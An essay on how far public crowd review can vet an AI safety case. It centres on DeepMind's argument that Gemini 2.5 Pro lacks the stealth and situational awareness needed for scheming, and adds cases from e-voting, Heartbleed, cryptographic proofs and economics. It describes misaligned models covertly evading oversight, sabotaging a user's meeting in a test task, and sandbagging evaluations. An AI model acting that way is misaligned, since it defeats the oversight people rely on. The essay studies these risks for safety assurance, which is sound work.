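# What public scrutiny can and cannot check in an AI safety case

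## Safety cases, their possible flaws, and what crowd review is

A safety case is a document that argues, with supporting evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This kind of argument is called an assurance argument, and engineers also write them about security and other critical properties. According to Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), safety regulation was at first a response to accidents. Investigators found out what had gone wrong, and authorities then required practices to prevent it from happening again. This works for building codes but works badly for novel machines, which fail in new ways. Modern guidelines are also meant to prevent failures that haven't happened yet. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, but it gives no explicit reason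 why meeting them should make the software trustworthy. A safety case states such reasons explicitly so that other people can dispute them.

AI developers and government AI safety institutes have since taken up the idea. Google DeepMind has published a safety case, and Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue for a stated level of risk from the company's models and may contain redactions. The method is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out that an assurance argument can state the reasons a system is safe but cannot create them, and that machine-learning systems may lack the designed structure that normally provides those reasons. Without that structure, a safety case has to rely mostly on test results and an argument about what they mean.

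### The parts of an assurance argument

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a paper that contains a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their subject was scheming, in which a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) pursues those goals covertly and evades the people overseeing it. They limited the case, loosely, to use inside the company and to the model's immediate successors within four months, so it has long lapsed as assurance about current models. It is still a good specimen of the form. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, who criticised it from outside, found it unusually explicit about its own structure. (Robin Bloomfield is an author of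 both works on assurance.)

At the top of an assurance argument stands a claim, a statement about the system that is either true or false. DeepMind's top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Two branches of smaller claims support it. The necessity branch holds that a misaligned model would need two abilities together in order to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, meaning the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and situational awareness, meaning the ability to learn facts about itself and its surroundings and to use them. The inability branch holds that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Write H for severe harm through scheming, S for top human-level stealth and A for sufficient situational awareness:

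H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

The conclusion follows because a model that lacks either ability does not have both. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny one of the two lines above it.

DeepMind supports the necessity branch with an analogy to employees. Companies watch their staff through code review and security monitoring, which has usually stopped all but the most skilled people from committing serious sabotage. An AI system under comparable oversight would therefore need comparable skill to do the same. DeepMind cites expert consensus for situational awareness.

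The inability branch relies on tests. In each of five stealth tasks, the model has an ordinary job and must also finish an illicit side job without being detected. In one task, the model is a personal assistant that must make its user miss a meeting. It has to read a reminder email, reply to it, delete it, and then remove the traces from a log that the user may check. Human participants always completed the steps before the log, and often remembered to clean the log too. The models almost never sent the reply or cleaned the log. Eleven other tasks test situational awareness. One checks whether a model will edit its configuration to lift a limit on its own output without being told to. DeepMind reported that the most capable models it tested passed two of the five stealth tasks and two of the eleven awareness tasks.

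Those scores are not yet evidence, a word Bloomfield and Rushby reserve for data that somebody has tied to a claim. They recommend doing this in two steps, first tying the data to a claim about something measured, then tying that claim to one about something useful. In DeepMind's case, the measured claim is that a model passed two of eleven tasks, and the useful claim is that it lacks the awareness scheming would take. The warrant is the reason that justifies moving from the first claim to the second, which here is that the tasks call on the same abilities as real scheming. Warrants also join smaller claims to larger ones. If an engineer argues that a system is safe by dealing with its hazards one at a time, the warrant has to include the statement that the list of hazards is complete.

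Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a measure of the weight of evidence from Keynes. The support that evidence E gives to claim C is log [P(C|E) / P(C)], the logarithm of the factor by which E raises the probability of C. By Bayes' theorem, that factor equals P(E|C) / P(E), so a test result carries weight only to the extent that it would be surprising if the claim were false. A model that had the abilities in question but deliberately underperformed, which evaluators call sandbagging, would fail the tests just as an incapable model would. The more probable a reader thinks sandbagging is, the closer the factor comes to 1 and its logarithm to 0, so two readers who agree on every score in DeepMind's paper can still give those scores very different weights.

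A reviewer's doubt becomes a defeater when it is stated as a specific objection to a specific point in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three kinds, and DeepMind's list of objections to its case includes an example of each. A rebutting defeater is an objection to a claim. DeepMind notes that an AI that acts much faster than people might escape oversight without being as stealthy as the best humans. An undercutting defeater is an objection to a warrant. In DeepMind's example, the stealth tasks may be too specific to reveal much about sabotage of code or research. An undermining defeater is an objection to the evidence, and DeepMind's example is that the human scores used for comparison are few and noisy.

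In Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme, an open defeater makes a claim unsupported. Even if the defeater proves correct, the claim normally remains unsupported rather than false, because the objection may show only that the argument was bad. The developer can refute the defeater, or change the argument or the system to address it. If the developer knowingly accepts the risk and leaves the defeater unresolved, it becomes a residual doubt. For example, engineers who build a system to survive two simultaneous faults know that three could occur. They estimate how likely that is and how serious the consequences would be, and record their decision to accept the risk. DeepMind judged that its case would hold for the near future despite the defeaters it listed, which amounts to accepting them as residual doubts.

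Bloomfield and Rushby also derive an upper bound on the probability that the top claim is false. The bound is the sum of the probabilities that some step leaves something out, that the evidence is misleading, and that some piece of reasoning does not apply where the argument uses it. It holds only if somebody has thought of all the doubts.

### Crowd review and its neighbours

One way to find more doubts about a safety case is crowd review, which is scrutiny open to anyone, by reviewers who select themselves and have only public material. Examples include a blog post that criticizes a published safety case in detail and a stranger's bug report on an open-source test suite. A review by one person still counts if it meets these conditions.

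In commissioned review, someone chooses an outside body to do the work and often gives it confidential material. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In peer review, an editor picks a few specialists to advise on whether a manuscript deserves publication. Red-teamers test the AI system, not the safety case, by trying to make it misbehave, and their findings may later serve as evidence in a safety case. In practice, these categories overlap. The review by Barrett and colleagues counts as crowd review because they worked from published documents, but DeepMind clarified for them beforehand what it meant by its top claim.

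AI companies have made a weak promise about the public's role in assessing the risks of their models. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other developers signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" outside actors, including the public, take part in that assessment (Fortune, 2025). A company can therefore keep the promise by saying that outside actors take no part. The commitments also let a company withhold details if sharing them "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society.

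### Six kinds of flaw

Whether a crowd could catch a flaw in a safety case depends on the kind of flaw. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched twenty years of literature and sorted the defeaters into seven categories: logical fallacies, operating context, validity of evidence, requirements, structure of the system, hostile action and uncertainty. Many of their examples concern small drones. One is the requirement that a drone's battery charge be sufficient for the flight, which has the defeater "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated".

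These categories sort doubts by where they arise. For judging crowd review, it is more useful to sort them by what a critic would have to do to prove them. Gohar and colleagues put errors of analysis and inadequate tests under the same heading, evidence validity. But anyone with the data can redo an analysis, while a critic who wants to show that a test was inadequate has to know which conditions it left out. The sorting below therefore separates the two.

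| Flaw | What has gone wrong | Example from DeepMind's case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong computation | A calculation or program gives the wrong output | A scoring script counts a completed cover-up as a failure (hypothetical) |
| Invalid inference | The conclusion does not follow, even from true premises | The argument concerns harm through scheming, but the top claim covers all severe harm |
| Doubtful premise | A claim that the argument starts from may be false | Humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm |
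| Missing hazard | The argument omits a route to harm | An employee gives the model too much access, and it causes an outage without any stealth |
| Unrepresentative evidence | The tests differ from the conditions that matter | The awareness tasks last one session, while a deployed system may accumulate memory over many |
| Misjudged acceptability | The developer accepts a risk that it should not accept | The company tolerates a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster because a rival would tolerate more (hypothetical) |

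Four of the examples come from Barrett and colleagues, and the rest are hypothetical. Some defects fit two rows, since an overlooked hazard usually also makes a premise false.

A reader who has the text and the code can point to the exact place where a computation is wrong or an inference is invalid, because the developer has written both down. To show that a premise is doubtful, a hazard is missing or the evidence is unrepresentative, a critic needs facts about the world or the deployment. Even when all the facts are known, people could still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. In another 2025 paper, which Barrett and colleagues quote, DeepMind researchers declined to set a threshold for severe harm and called the question "the purview of society", but society has no procedure for answering it for a safety case.

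### The argument against relying on crowds

The reasons for doubting that crowd review can vet a safety case form an argument with three premises:

1. Crowds correct errors reliably when one finder can give a repeatable demonstration, meaning a showing of the error that any competent person can reproduce without trusting the finder.
2. Many flaws in assurance arguments allow no such demonstration, because they lie in contested assumptions, undisclosed evidence or expert judgment.
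3. Adding reviewers does not remove those obstacles.
4. So crowd review will miss such flaws, or raise them without settling them.

A contested assumption is a premise that informed people disagree about and that the available data do not settle. Undisclosed evidence is evidence that the argument relies on but the public cannot see. Expert judgment here means a conclusion that someone reached without a stated procedure that another person could follow to reach it from the same inputs.

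The premise about demonstrations is the easiest to test, because it applies most naturally to executable artifacts, meaning anything a person can run or check mechanically, such as code, a spreadsheet, an evaluation task or a formal proof. The premise would look weak if demonstrable errors often remained for years in code or proofs that many people had read, or if the people responsible often ignored demonstrations. Safety cases contain executable artifacts. DeepMind released its evaluations as open source, so an outsider with better prompts or tools might get Gemini 2.5 Pro to pass tasks it had failed, and could then publish the method. The inability branch holds if the model lacks either stealth or awareness, so the outsider would have to succeed on both to refute it. Claims of inability are unusually vulnerable to this kind of attack, because no number of failures proves them and reproducible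 successes refute them.

There is almost no data on how many flaws cannot be demonstrated. After a long search, Gohar and colleagues had six safety arguments from ten papers, and their categories do not separate the defeaters that somebody could demonstrate from the rest. The second premise would fail if a count over published AI safety arguments showed that most of the serious flaws could be traced to a faulty calculation or a test that anyone could rerun. It would also be weaker if critics regularly found ways to test contested assumptions with experiments.

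Rushby finds no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments, whose premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Every step from test scores to safety is inductive, so two competent readers can weigh the same tests differently and neither can show the other a mistake. Developers also acknowledge using judgment. In its report on the later model Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says that its scenarios of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm draw partly on internal expert judgment, and that the resulting estimates are highly uncertain because of a lack of historical and empirical data.

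Adding reviewers could help with each obstacle. A larger crowd still can't read what a company has withheld, but it is more likely to include someone who can reconstruct the missing facts from other sources. It might also include someone who devises a test that both sides of a dispute will accept. The premise that more reviewers don't help seems weakest for expert judgment. If the averaged estimates of many outsiders matched events better than the estimates of a developer's own specialists, more reviewers would help even if none of them could demonstrate that they were right. Evidence that any of these happens often would count against the premise.

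The reasoning also has a gap. The first premise gives a condition under which crowds succeed, but it does not follow that they fail wherever the condition is absent. That inference is the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which Bloomfield and Rushby guard against in their own rules for assurance arguments. The conclusion needs a further premise, that crowds seldom settle a dispute by any other route. This is plausible for safety cases, mainly because nobody has to answer a stranger's defeater, so a developer can keep relying on a claim that is unsupported in the technical sense. But the premise is empirical and could be wrong. Evidence against it would be a case in which a public critic got a developer to give up an assumption that no one could refute by demonstration, and informed people on both sides then regarded the matter as closed. A reworded document would be weaker evidence, since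 a company can change its wording just to end an argument.

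## Errors an outsider can demonstrate in code and proofs

Suppose a company publishes a program that sorts numbers, and a stranger discovers that it turns the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2. She posts the list, and anyone who doubts her can run the program on it and see the wrong answer. Crowd review works well for errors in executable artifacts because an outsider can obtain the artifact, run it, compare the result with an agreed standard of correctness, and publish an input that makes it fail.

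Finding an input that makes a program fail can take months, because the finder may have to understand the whole program or search through a huge number of inputs, but checking that input takes minutes. Nobody needs to know who found it or whether she has a grudge against the company, because the check gives the same result either way. Public review can work even if most reviewers find nothing, as long as one succeeds and mistaken reports don't take too much work to sort out.

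To demonstrate an error, outsiders must be able to get the artifact, run it and publish what they find. They can't do this if a test runs only on a company's internal servers. There must also be a standard clear enough that the finder and the developer agree on whether the output is wrong. A program that grades essays would lack such a standard if teachers disagreed about the grades. Finally, other people must be able to check the error without much time or money. A claim about what would happen if a developer retrained a large model from scratch may be precise, but almost nobody can afford to check it.

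### The Swiss Post voting system

In early 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal service, was seeking certification for an internet voting system, written by the company Scytl, that cantons could offer to all their voters. A federal ordinance required the source code to be free and easy to obtain online and entitled anyone to run it and publish studies of it. Swiss Post released the certified code on 7 February. Less than five weeks later, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, showed that someone running part of the system could change votes and still pass the check meant to detect the change.

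Voters send in encrypted votes, and a series of servers shuffles and re-encrypts them before anyone decrypts them, so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. A dishonest server could replace some votes during the shuffle, so each server must produce a mathematical proof that the votes it sends out are the ones it received, without revealing how it reordered them. Auditors check the proof with verification software.

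These proofs use commitments, which work like numbers in sealed envelopes. In the simplest version, a server commits to a number a by choosing a random number r and publishing

H^r × G^a

where H and G are public elements of a mathematical group in which it is easy to raise an element to a power but practically impossible to work out the power from the result. Later the server "opens" the commitment by revealing a and r. The server can't change its mind about a, provided that it doesn't know the number e for which G = H^e. If it does know e, the commitment is just H^(r + ea), and the server can claim that it committed to a different number b by revealing

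r′ = r + e(a − b)

in place of r. For example, with e = 5, a = 2 and r = 10, the commitment is H^20. The server can later claim that it had committed to 3, with r′ = 5, because 5 + 5 × 3 is also 20. Cryptographers call secret knowledge such as e a trapdoor.

In Scytl's code, each server generated its own H and G by raising a fixed element to random exponents. A server that kept those exponents could work out e, and the proof gave auditors no evidence that the server had erased them. Lewis and colleagues found no sign that anyone had introduced the flaw on purpose. They thought it was consistent with well-intentioned programmers not fully understanding the security assumptions of a complex protocol.

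To demonstrate the flaw, Lewis, Pereira and Teague published the records of fake shuffles. In one of them the incoming votes are 2, 2, 3 and 7, where each number stands for a candidate, and the outgoing votes are 2, 3, 3 and 7. Scytl's verification code accepts the accompanying proof. A person with a copy of the system can confirm this by putting the files in place, setting a path and running a single test. Many programmers could do that, though few people could have constructed the fake proof. Encryption normally hides the votes, so they also published a version with all the random numbers set to zero, in which a reader can see the substitution directly.

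The standard of correctness was also clear. The system was supposed to have "complete verifiability", which means that the check must work even if all the server-side components except one are dishonest. Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* said that an attacker would have needed control of the company's secured infrastructure and help from several insiders. That might have been a good defence in a dispute about how likely an attack was, but the system was required to guard against insiders too. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) accordingly treated the flaw as significant and the system as failing the legal requirements.

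Access was the weakest of the three conditions. Scytl (2019) explained that researchers had to accept an agreement before entering the official repository. Haines, Lewis and colleagues report in *How not to prove your election outcome* that the agreement prohibited researchers from publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after their last communication with the owners about it. But unofficial copies also circulated. Lewis, Pereira and Teague never enrolled. They downloaded one of these copies, and researchers with official access confirmed that it was authentic. If accepting the official terms had been the only way to get the code, the public would have waited longer for the demonstration. The Chancellery later told Swiss Post to review the terms.

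Swiss Post disclosed that the error had already come to light in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it then. The flaw had also survived certification, but Scytl corrected the code within days of the public demonstration. This is good evidence that such demonstrations are effective, though weaker evidence that the fix was complete. Lewis and colleagues had not seen the new code. They thought the new way of generating H and G was appropriate but warned that other parameters might need the same treatment.

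A second flaw had more serious consequences, because it affected a system that four cantons were already using. Swiss voters receive a sheet of codes by post. After voting online, they compare the codes on the screen with the sheet to check that the system recorded their choices. The voter's computer has to prove to the server that the encrypted vote matches the codes it is requesting. As part of this proof, it computes its own challenge by feeding data into a function that produces an unpredictable number. Scytl's code omitted part of the statement being proved from that data, so a malicious program on the voter's computer could choose that part after it knew the challenge. Haines and colleagues showed that such a program could submit a nonsense vote and still obtain the right codes, so the voter would notice nothing. Officials would find that the vote was invalid when they decrypted it.

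Swiss Post withdrew its system from the vote of 19 May. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019) reported no indication that anyone had used the flaws to manipulate earlier votes. Haines and colleagues also found one of the weaknesses in a system used for a state election in New South Wales. They pointed out that many other countries buy from the same vendor without publishing their code.

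What the reviewers examined and knew mattered more than their number. While Lewis and her colleagues were reading the code, more than 3,000 hackers were attacking a running copy of the system in an official intrusion test. The Chancellery classified 16 of the hackers' reports as breaches of best practice and none as a major risk. A handful of specialists who studied the code and documents found the serious flaws. At least three teams found the shuffle flaw independently, including Lewis's, Thomas Haines's in Norway and Rolf Haenni's in Bern. The flaw gave attackers no way to break in, so attacking the running system was unlikely to reveal it.

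The authorities then asked some of the critics to review the system. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* contains reports that it commissioned from Teague, Pereira, Haenni and others. Swiss Post bought the rights to the code in 2020 and, according to its *FAQ Answers to frequently asked questions and definition of terms*, now lets anyone compile, test, share and modify it. Cantons resumed trials in 2023. Dauner (2026), writing for Swiss Post in *Hacker test passed*, reported that testers submitted 85 reports during a public test in July 2026 and that the company confirmed six, none of them critical. This result is encouraging but limited evidence, because the 2019 intrusion test also produced no major findings.

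### Heartbleed

Specialists had reasons to examine the Swiss code, because its release was well publicised and it would count votes. Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, shows what can happen when they lack such reasons. OpenSSL is an open-source library that many websites and email servers use to encrypt their connections. Its optional Heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the message's actual length, so someone could send a few bytes, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive the few bytes followed by whatever came next in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords or the site's private encryption keys.

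OpenSSL's developers added the code containing the Heartbleed bug on 31 December 2011 and released it on 14 March 2012. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reports that Neel Mehta of Google discovered the bug in March 2014 and that the security firm Codenomicon found it independently within two weeks. By then, 24 to 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable.

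All three conditions for a demonstration had held for two years. Anyone could read the code, nobody thought a server should hand over its private keys, and a single message was enough to test for the bug. The fix was a simple length check. Durumeric and colleagues note that people paid little attention to the Heartbeat feature, that OpenSSL received negligible support for software of its importance, and that a code review would probably have uncovered the bug. They may be too optimistic about reviews, since one of OpenSSL's core developers had reviewed the new code before adding it and missed the error.

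Once the finders had demonstrated the bug, fixes came quickly. Google patched its own servers on the day of the discovery, and OpenSSL published a corrected version on 7 April. The operators of every vulnerable site in the top 500 had installed a fix within 48 hours of the disclosure. Smaller operators were slower, and 3 percent of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. The ease of checking for the bug also helped attackers. Durumeric and colleagues examined network traffic recorded at four sites and found no evidence of attacks before the disclosure, but attempts began less than a day after it.

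The researchers' scanner for the Heartbleed bug also shows how much less a passed test proves than a failed one. It sent harmless Heartbeat messages to servers and recorded which ones gave the faulty response. When it reported a server as vulnerable, it was right. But it recorded a server as safe if the test timed out, and the researchers estimated that this made it miss between 6.5 and 10.5 percent of cases. An outsider who reruns a developer's safety tests and gets the same reassuring results faces a similar problem, because an error in the testing software may be why nothing went wrong.

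### A gap in a published proof

Mathematical proofs seem even better suited to outside checking than code, since a proof is supposed to let every reader confirm its conclusion. In 1994 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption. It became the industry standard for use with the RSA encryption function, partly because people believed that a proof guaranteed its security against a powerful kind of attack. In this attack, the adversary tries to learn what an encrypted message contains and may ask for the decryption of any other encrypted message, including ones he has designed with the target in mind.

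In *OAEP Reconsidered*, Shoup (2000) pointed out that no complete proof existed. Bellare and Rogaway had proved that OAEP had a property called plaintext awareness, which roughly means that nobody can produce a valid encrypted message without already knowing what it says. They then claimed, without proof, that this property implied security against the attack. Their reasoning overlooked an adversary who alters the target to make a new encrypted message, thereby reusing random data he has never seen.

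Shoup described an attack that would work if the encryption function let the adversary alter the target ciphertext so that it decrypts to the original message with certain bits flipped. The adversary asks for the decryption of the altered ciphertext, flips the same bits back, and has the original message. Shoup couldn't exhibit an encryption function that would allow this against OAEP, but he proved that OAEP can't have a security proof of the standard type, which has to work for every encryption function of the relevant kind.

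Shoup found no attack on OAEP as people used it with RSA. That combination turned out to be secure in the original proof's model because of the algebra of RSA. He sketched a proof for one version, and other cryptographers soon extended the result. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, his defeater had left the security claim unsupported rather than false, and the new proofs gave it different support.

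About six years passed between the original paper and Shoup's, even though the step was missing from a published text about an industry standard. This counts against the first premise more than Heartbleed does, because the people who relied on the proof included experts who could have followed it. It isn't clear how many of them tried. But errors also remained after experts had looked hard. *Beyond Provable Security Verifiable IND-CCA Security of OAEP* presents a later, computer-checkable proof and corrects minor glitches that had remained in published proofs through repeated scrutiny and amendment. Researchers did a great deal of work to put the proof in this form, and anyone can now verify it with little effort by running a small checking program instead of following the argument themselves.

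These cases support the first premise as a claim about correcting errors, but they count against it if it also claims that outsiders will find them. Openness lets others check an error once somebody has found it, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody looks. Nobody knows how often demonstrable errors go unnoticed. So if a developer open-sources its evaluations and receives no complaints, it can't take that as evidence that they are sound unless it has some idea who examined them and how carefully.

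### When the specification is wrong

Running an artifact is least helpful when a program does exactly what its specification requires but the specification is wrong. In the Swiss system, for example, the servers had to prove that they had decrypted the votes correctly. Haines and colleagues noticed that Scytl's security report and the protocol specification described different methods for this. The report's method appeared to be correct, but the programmers had followed the specification, whose method allowed someone to replace valid votes with nonsense and still pass verification. A tester who compared the program with the specification would have found that they agreed.

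A formal proof can have the same weakness. Scytl had a proof that its voting system was secure, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think it contained an error. But the proof assumed that the shuffle check worked, and it didn't model how the servers generated H and G. As Lewis and colleagues put it, "when the axioms are mistaken the conclusions are not valid". A contributor to the cryptography mailing-list thread *Security proofs prove non-failproof* similarly wrote that the properties proved about formally verified software "might be the wrong properties entirely".

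Outsiders could still demonstrate the Swiss errors because they could appeal to a more basic standard than the specification. The law required, and the developers accepted, that the votes that come out of the system must be the votes that went in. Critics of a faulty specification need a standard like this, and it must be precise enough for people to recognise a violation.

AI evaluations often lack an accepted standard for checking whether they measure the right thing. If the scoring script for DeepMind's missed-meeting task gave a wrong result, an outsider could prove it by rerunning the script. But DeepMind itself listed the doubt that such tasks may reveal little about sabotage of research, and if the script works, an outsider who raises that doubt has no wrong output to publish. To show that the task measures the wrong thing, she would need an accepted way of telling whether a model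 could carry out such sabotage, and the task exists because nobody has one.

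## Contested assumptions, where everyone has the data and still disagrees

A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. In the early 1970s, American regulators needed to know the effect of a dose about 200 times smaller, roughly what they allowed people living near nuclear plants to receive each year. If mutations increase in proportion to the dose, the small dose raises the rate by 1/200, or 0.5 percent. If they increase with the square of the dose, it raises the rate by (1/200)², or 0.0025 percent. Both curves give the same answer at 30 roentgens, where experimenters could measure the effect. In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg estimated that testing the 0.5 percent figure directly, at the 95 percent confidence level, would take about 8 billion mice. Indirect experiments favoured the squared curve, but he considered them only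 suggestive.

The straight line is a contested assumption because informed people disagree about it and the available data don't settle it. If a regulator wrote that the doubling dose was 300 roentgens, he would be making a false statement, which anyone could correct by looking up the experiments. Whether cheap electricity is worth the small dose is a value judgment, because people could disagree about it even if they knew the dose's exact effect. Uncertainty is harder to separate from a contested assumption. The doubling dose has a margin of error, but researchers who accept the same method agree on how wide it is and how more mice would narrow it. People who disagree about the curve don't agree on how uncertain they should be or how more data would reduce that uncertainty.

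Weinberg called questions like the one about small doses trans-scientific. They are questions of fact that scientists can state precisely but can't answer. Sometimes an answer would cost too much, as with the mice. Sometimes the subject varies too much for reliable prediction, as when President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban crisis. Weinberg also included questions that turn out to be about values, so his category is broader than contested assumptions. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, found the idea useful but objected that he had mixed questions scientists can never answer with ones they can't answer yet. The difference matters for AI safety cases because a better experiment next year might settle a question that nobody can settle now.

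Weinberg's example of a reactor accident is closer to a safety case. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophe at about one in ten million per reactor per year. Observing one would take, on average, 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years, so they calculated the figure from the failure rates of components. They had no proof that they had thought of every way a reactor could fail. Experts agreed that a catastrophe would follow if every safety rod failed just as the turbine tripped and no other protection was in place, but they disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together. Readers of an AI safety case can likewise agree that the conclusion follows from the premises but disagree about a premise.

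### A spreadsheet error and a disputed average

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt". They sorted the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 advanced economies by public debt as a share of annual output (GDP). Average growth was about 3 or 4 percent a year when debt was below 90 percent of GDP, and −0.1 percent when it was above. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending cited the result widely.

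Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce it and failed. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their country data online but had not said exactly which series, years and methods they used. Herndon's professor, Robert Pollin, at first assumed his student must be wrong, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their working spreadsheet.

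*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) reports that a formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Anyone with the spreadsheet could check this, and Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the error soon after the critics posted their working paper.

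Herndon and colleagues also objected to two choices that were not slips. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some years just after the Second World War when Australia, Canada and New Zealand had high debts and, mostly, fast growth. They had kept the same years for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of the four. They had also averaged each country's high-debt years first and then averaged the countries, so that a country with one such year counted as much as a country with 19. Britain had 19 high-debt years, with average growth of 2.4 percent. New Zealand, after the exclusions, had one, with growth of −7.6 percent. If these were the only two countries, averaging by country would give

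(2.4 − 7.6) / 2 = −2.6 percent

while counting every year equally would give

(19 × 2.4 − 7.6) / 20 = 1.9 percent.

The critics recalculated average growth above the 90 percent mark with each choice alone and in combination:

| What the calculation contains | Average growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| All data, every year counted equally | 2.2 |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9 |
| Excluded years only | 1.9 |
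| Averaging by country only | 1.9 |
| Spreadsheet error and excluded years | 1.7 |
| Spreadsheet error and averaging by country | 1.4 |
| Excluded years and averaging by country | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.0 |
| All three, plus a copying slip in New Zealand's figure | −0.1 |

The spreadsheet error alone lowered the figure by 0.3 points. Excluding some years and averaging by country would each have lowered it by the same amount alone, but together they lowered it by 1.9 points, because the exclusions left New Zealand with a single terrible year and the averaging gave that year a seventh of the total weight. Someone who checked only the formulas would have found a real mistake but missed most of the problem.

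In their correction, Reinhart and Rogoff restored the missing data but kept averaging by country. Herndon and colleagues thought this method arbitrary and complained that Reinhart and Rogoff had never defended it in substance. But they also mentioned an argument for it, that a country's growth in one year is related to its growth in the next, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in New Zealand. The right weight depends on how strong that relation is and on whether the question concerns a typical country or a typical year. Rerunning the spreadsheet can't determine that weight. Pollin (2014) was still defending the critique the following year, in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*.

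By then, with all the data included, the choice of weighting changed average growth in high-debt years only from 2.2 to 1.9 percent. For medians, which Reinhart and Rogoff said they trusted more, their own method now gave 2.5 percent and their critics' method 2.3. They also accepted that there was no clear level of debt beyond which growth falls sharply. So public criticism did get them to give up a substantive claim, though it helped that anyone could recalculate the file.

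Herndon and colleagues shared the original paper's larger assumption that high debt slows growth. But a recession can also cause high debt, because tax revenue falls and governments spend more. A table of growth rates sorted by debt looks much the same in either case, so even an error-free spreadsheet would not have shown which caused the other.

### An epidemic model that gave the same answers twice

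In March 2020 a group at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson warned that COVID-19 could kill up to half a million people in the United Kingdom if the government did nothing. The warning was one of the main reasons for the lockdown that followed. The group based it on CovidSim, a program that simulates individual people infecting one another at home, school, university and work, and did not release the code straight away. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reported that software engineers had called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess".

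Stephen Eglen, a mathematician at Cambridge, ran the program independently. The University of Cambridge announced that his numbers showed the same trends as those in the Imperial report and mostly differed from them by less than 5 percent. He did not review the epidemiology. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* describes another successful rerun. These checks were a good answer to the suspicion that the results came from a programming mistake, but rerunning a program with the same inputs cannot show whether those inputs are right.

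CovidSim has 940 inputs. Computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań, with advice from the Imperial group, narrowed these down to 19 that seemed to matter, gave each a plausible range, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios. Relative to the averages, the results varied two to three times as much as the inputs did. In one scenario, the new runs averaged almost twice the 8,700 deaths the Imperial group had predicted, and a few runs gave five or six times the prediction. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in that scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on how often people meet, and the delay before sick people isolate.

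None of this proved that the Imperial group had chosen its inputs badly. The group's main message was that the country needed several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. It never claimed that its settings would match the deaths of the coming months. Some of the doubt was also ordinary uncertainty, which research can reduce. *Reproducing the long term predictions* concludes that CovidSim would have forecast the epidemic well if its users had assumed a higher initial value of R0, the number of people each case infects at the start. But that finding came after the government had made its decision. An AI developer faces the same difficulty if only deployment can provide the evidence to settle an assumption.

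The reruns with varied inputs are also a kind of demonstration. They let any competent person confirm that the predicted deaths depend heavily on how well people keep to social distancing, though they can't show how well people will do so. An outsider can therefore sometimes prove that an assumption matters without being able to prove it wrong. To prove that it matters, she needs a program or formula that derives the conclusion from the assumption, and AI safety cases mostly connect the two in prose.

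### Many teams and one set of data

Reinhart and Rogoff were on the opposite side of a political argument from their critics, which may explain why they disagreed. To test whether neutral experts would agree, researchers have given many teams the same data and the same question.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams chose their own methods and commented on one another's approaches before finalizing their analyses. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, or 31 percent higher odds of a red card for dark-skinned players. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Differences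 in expertise, prior beliefs and peer ratings of the methods did not explain the spread in estimates.

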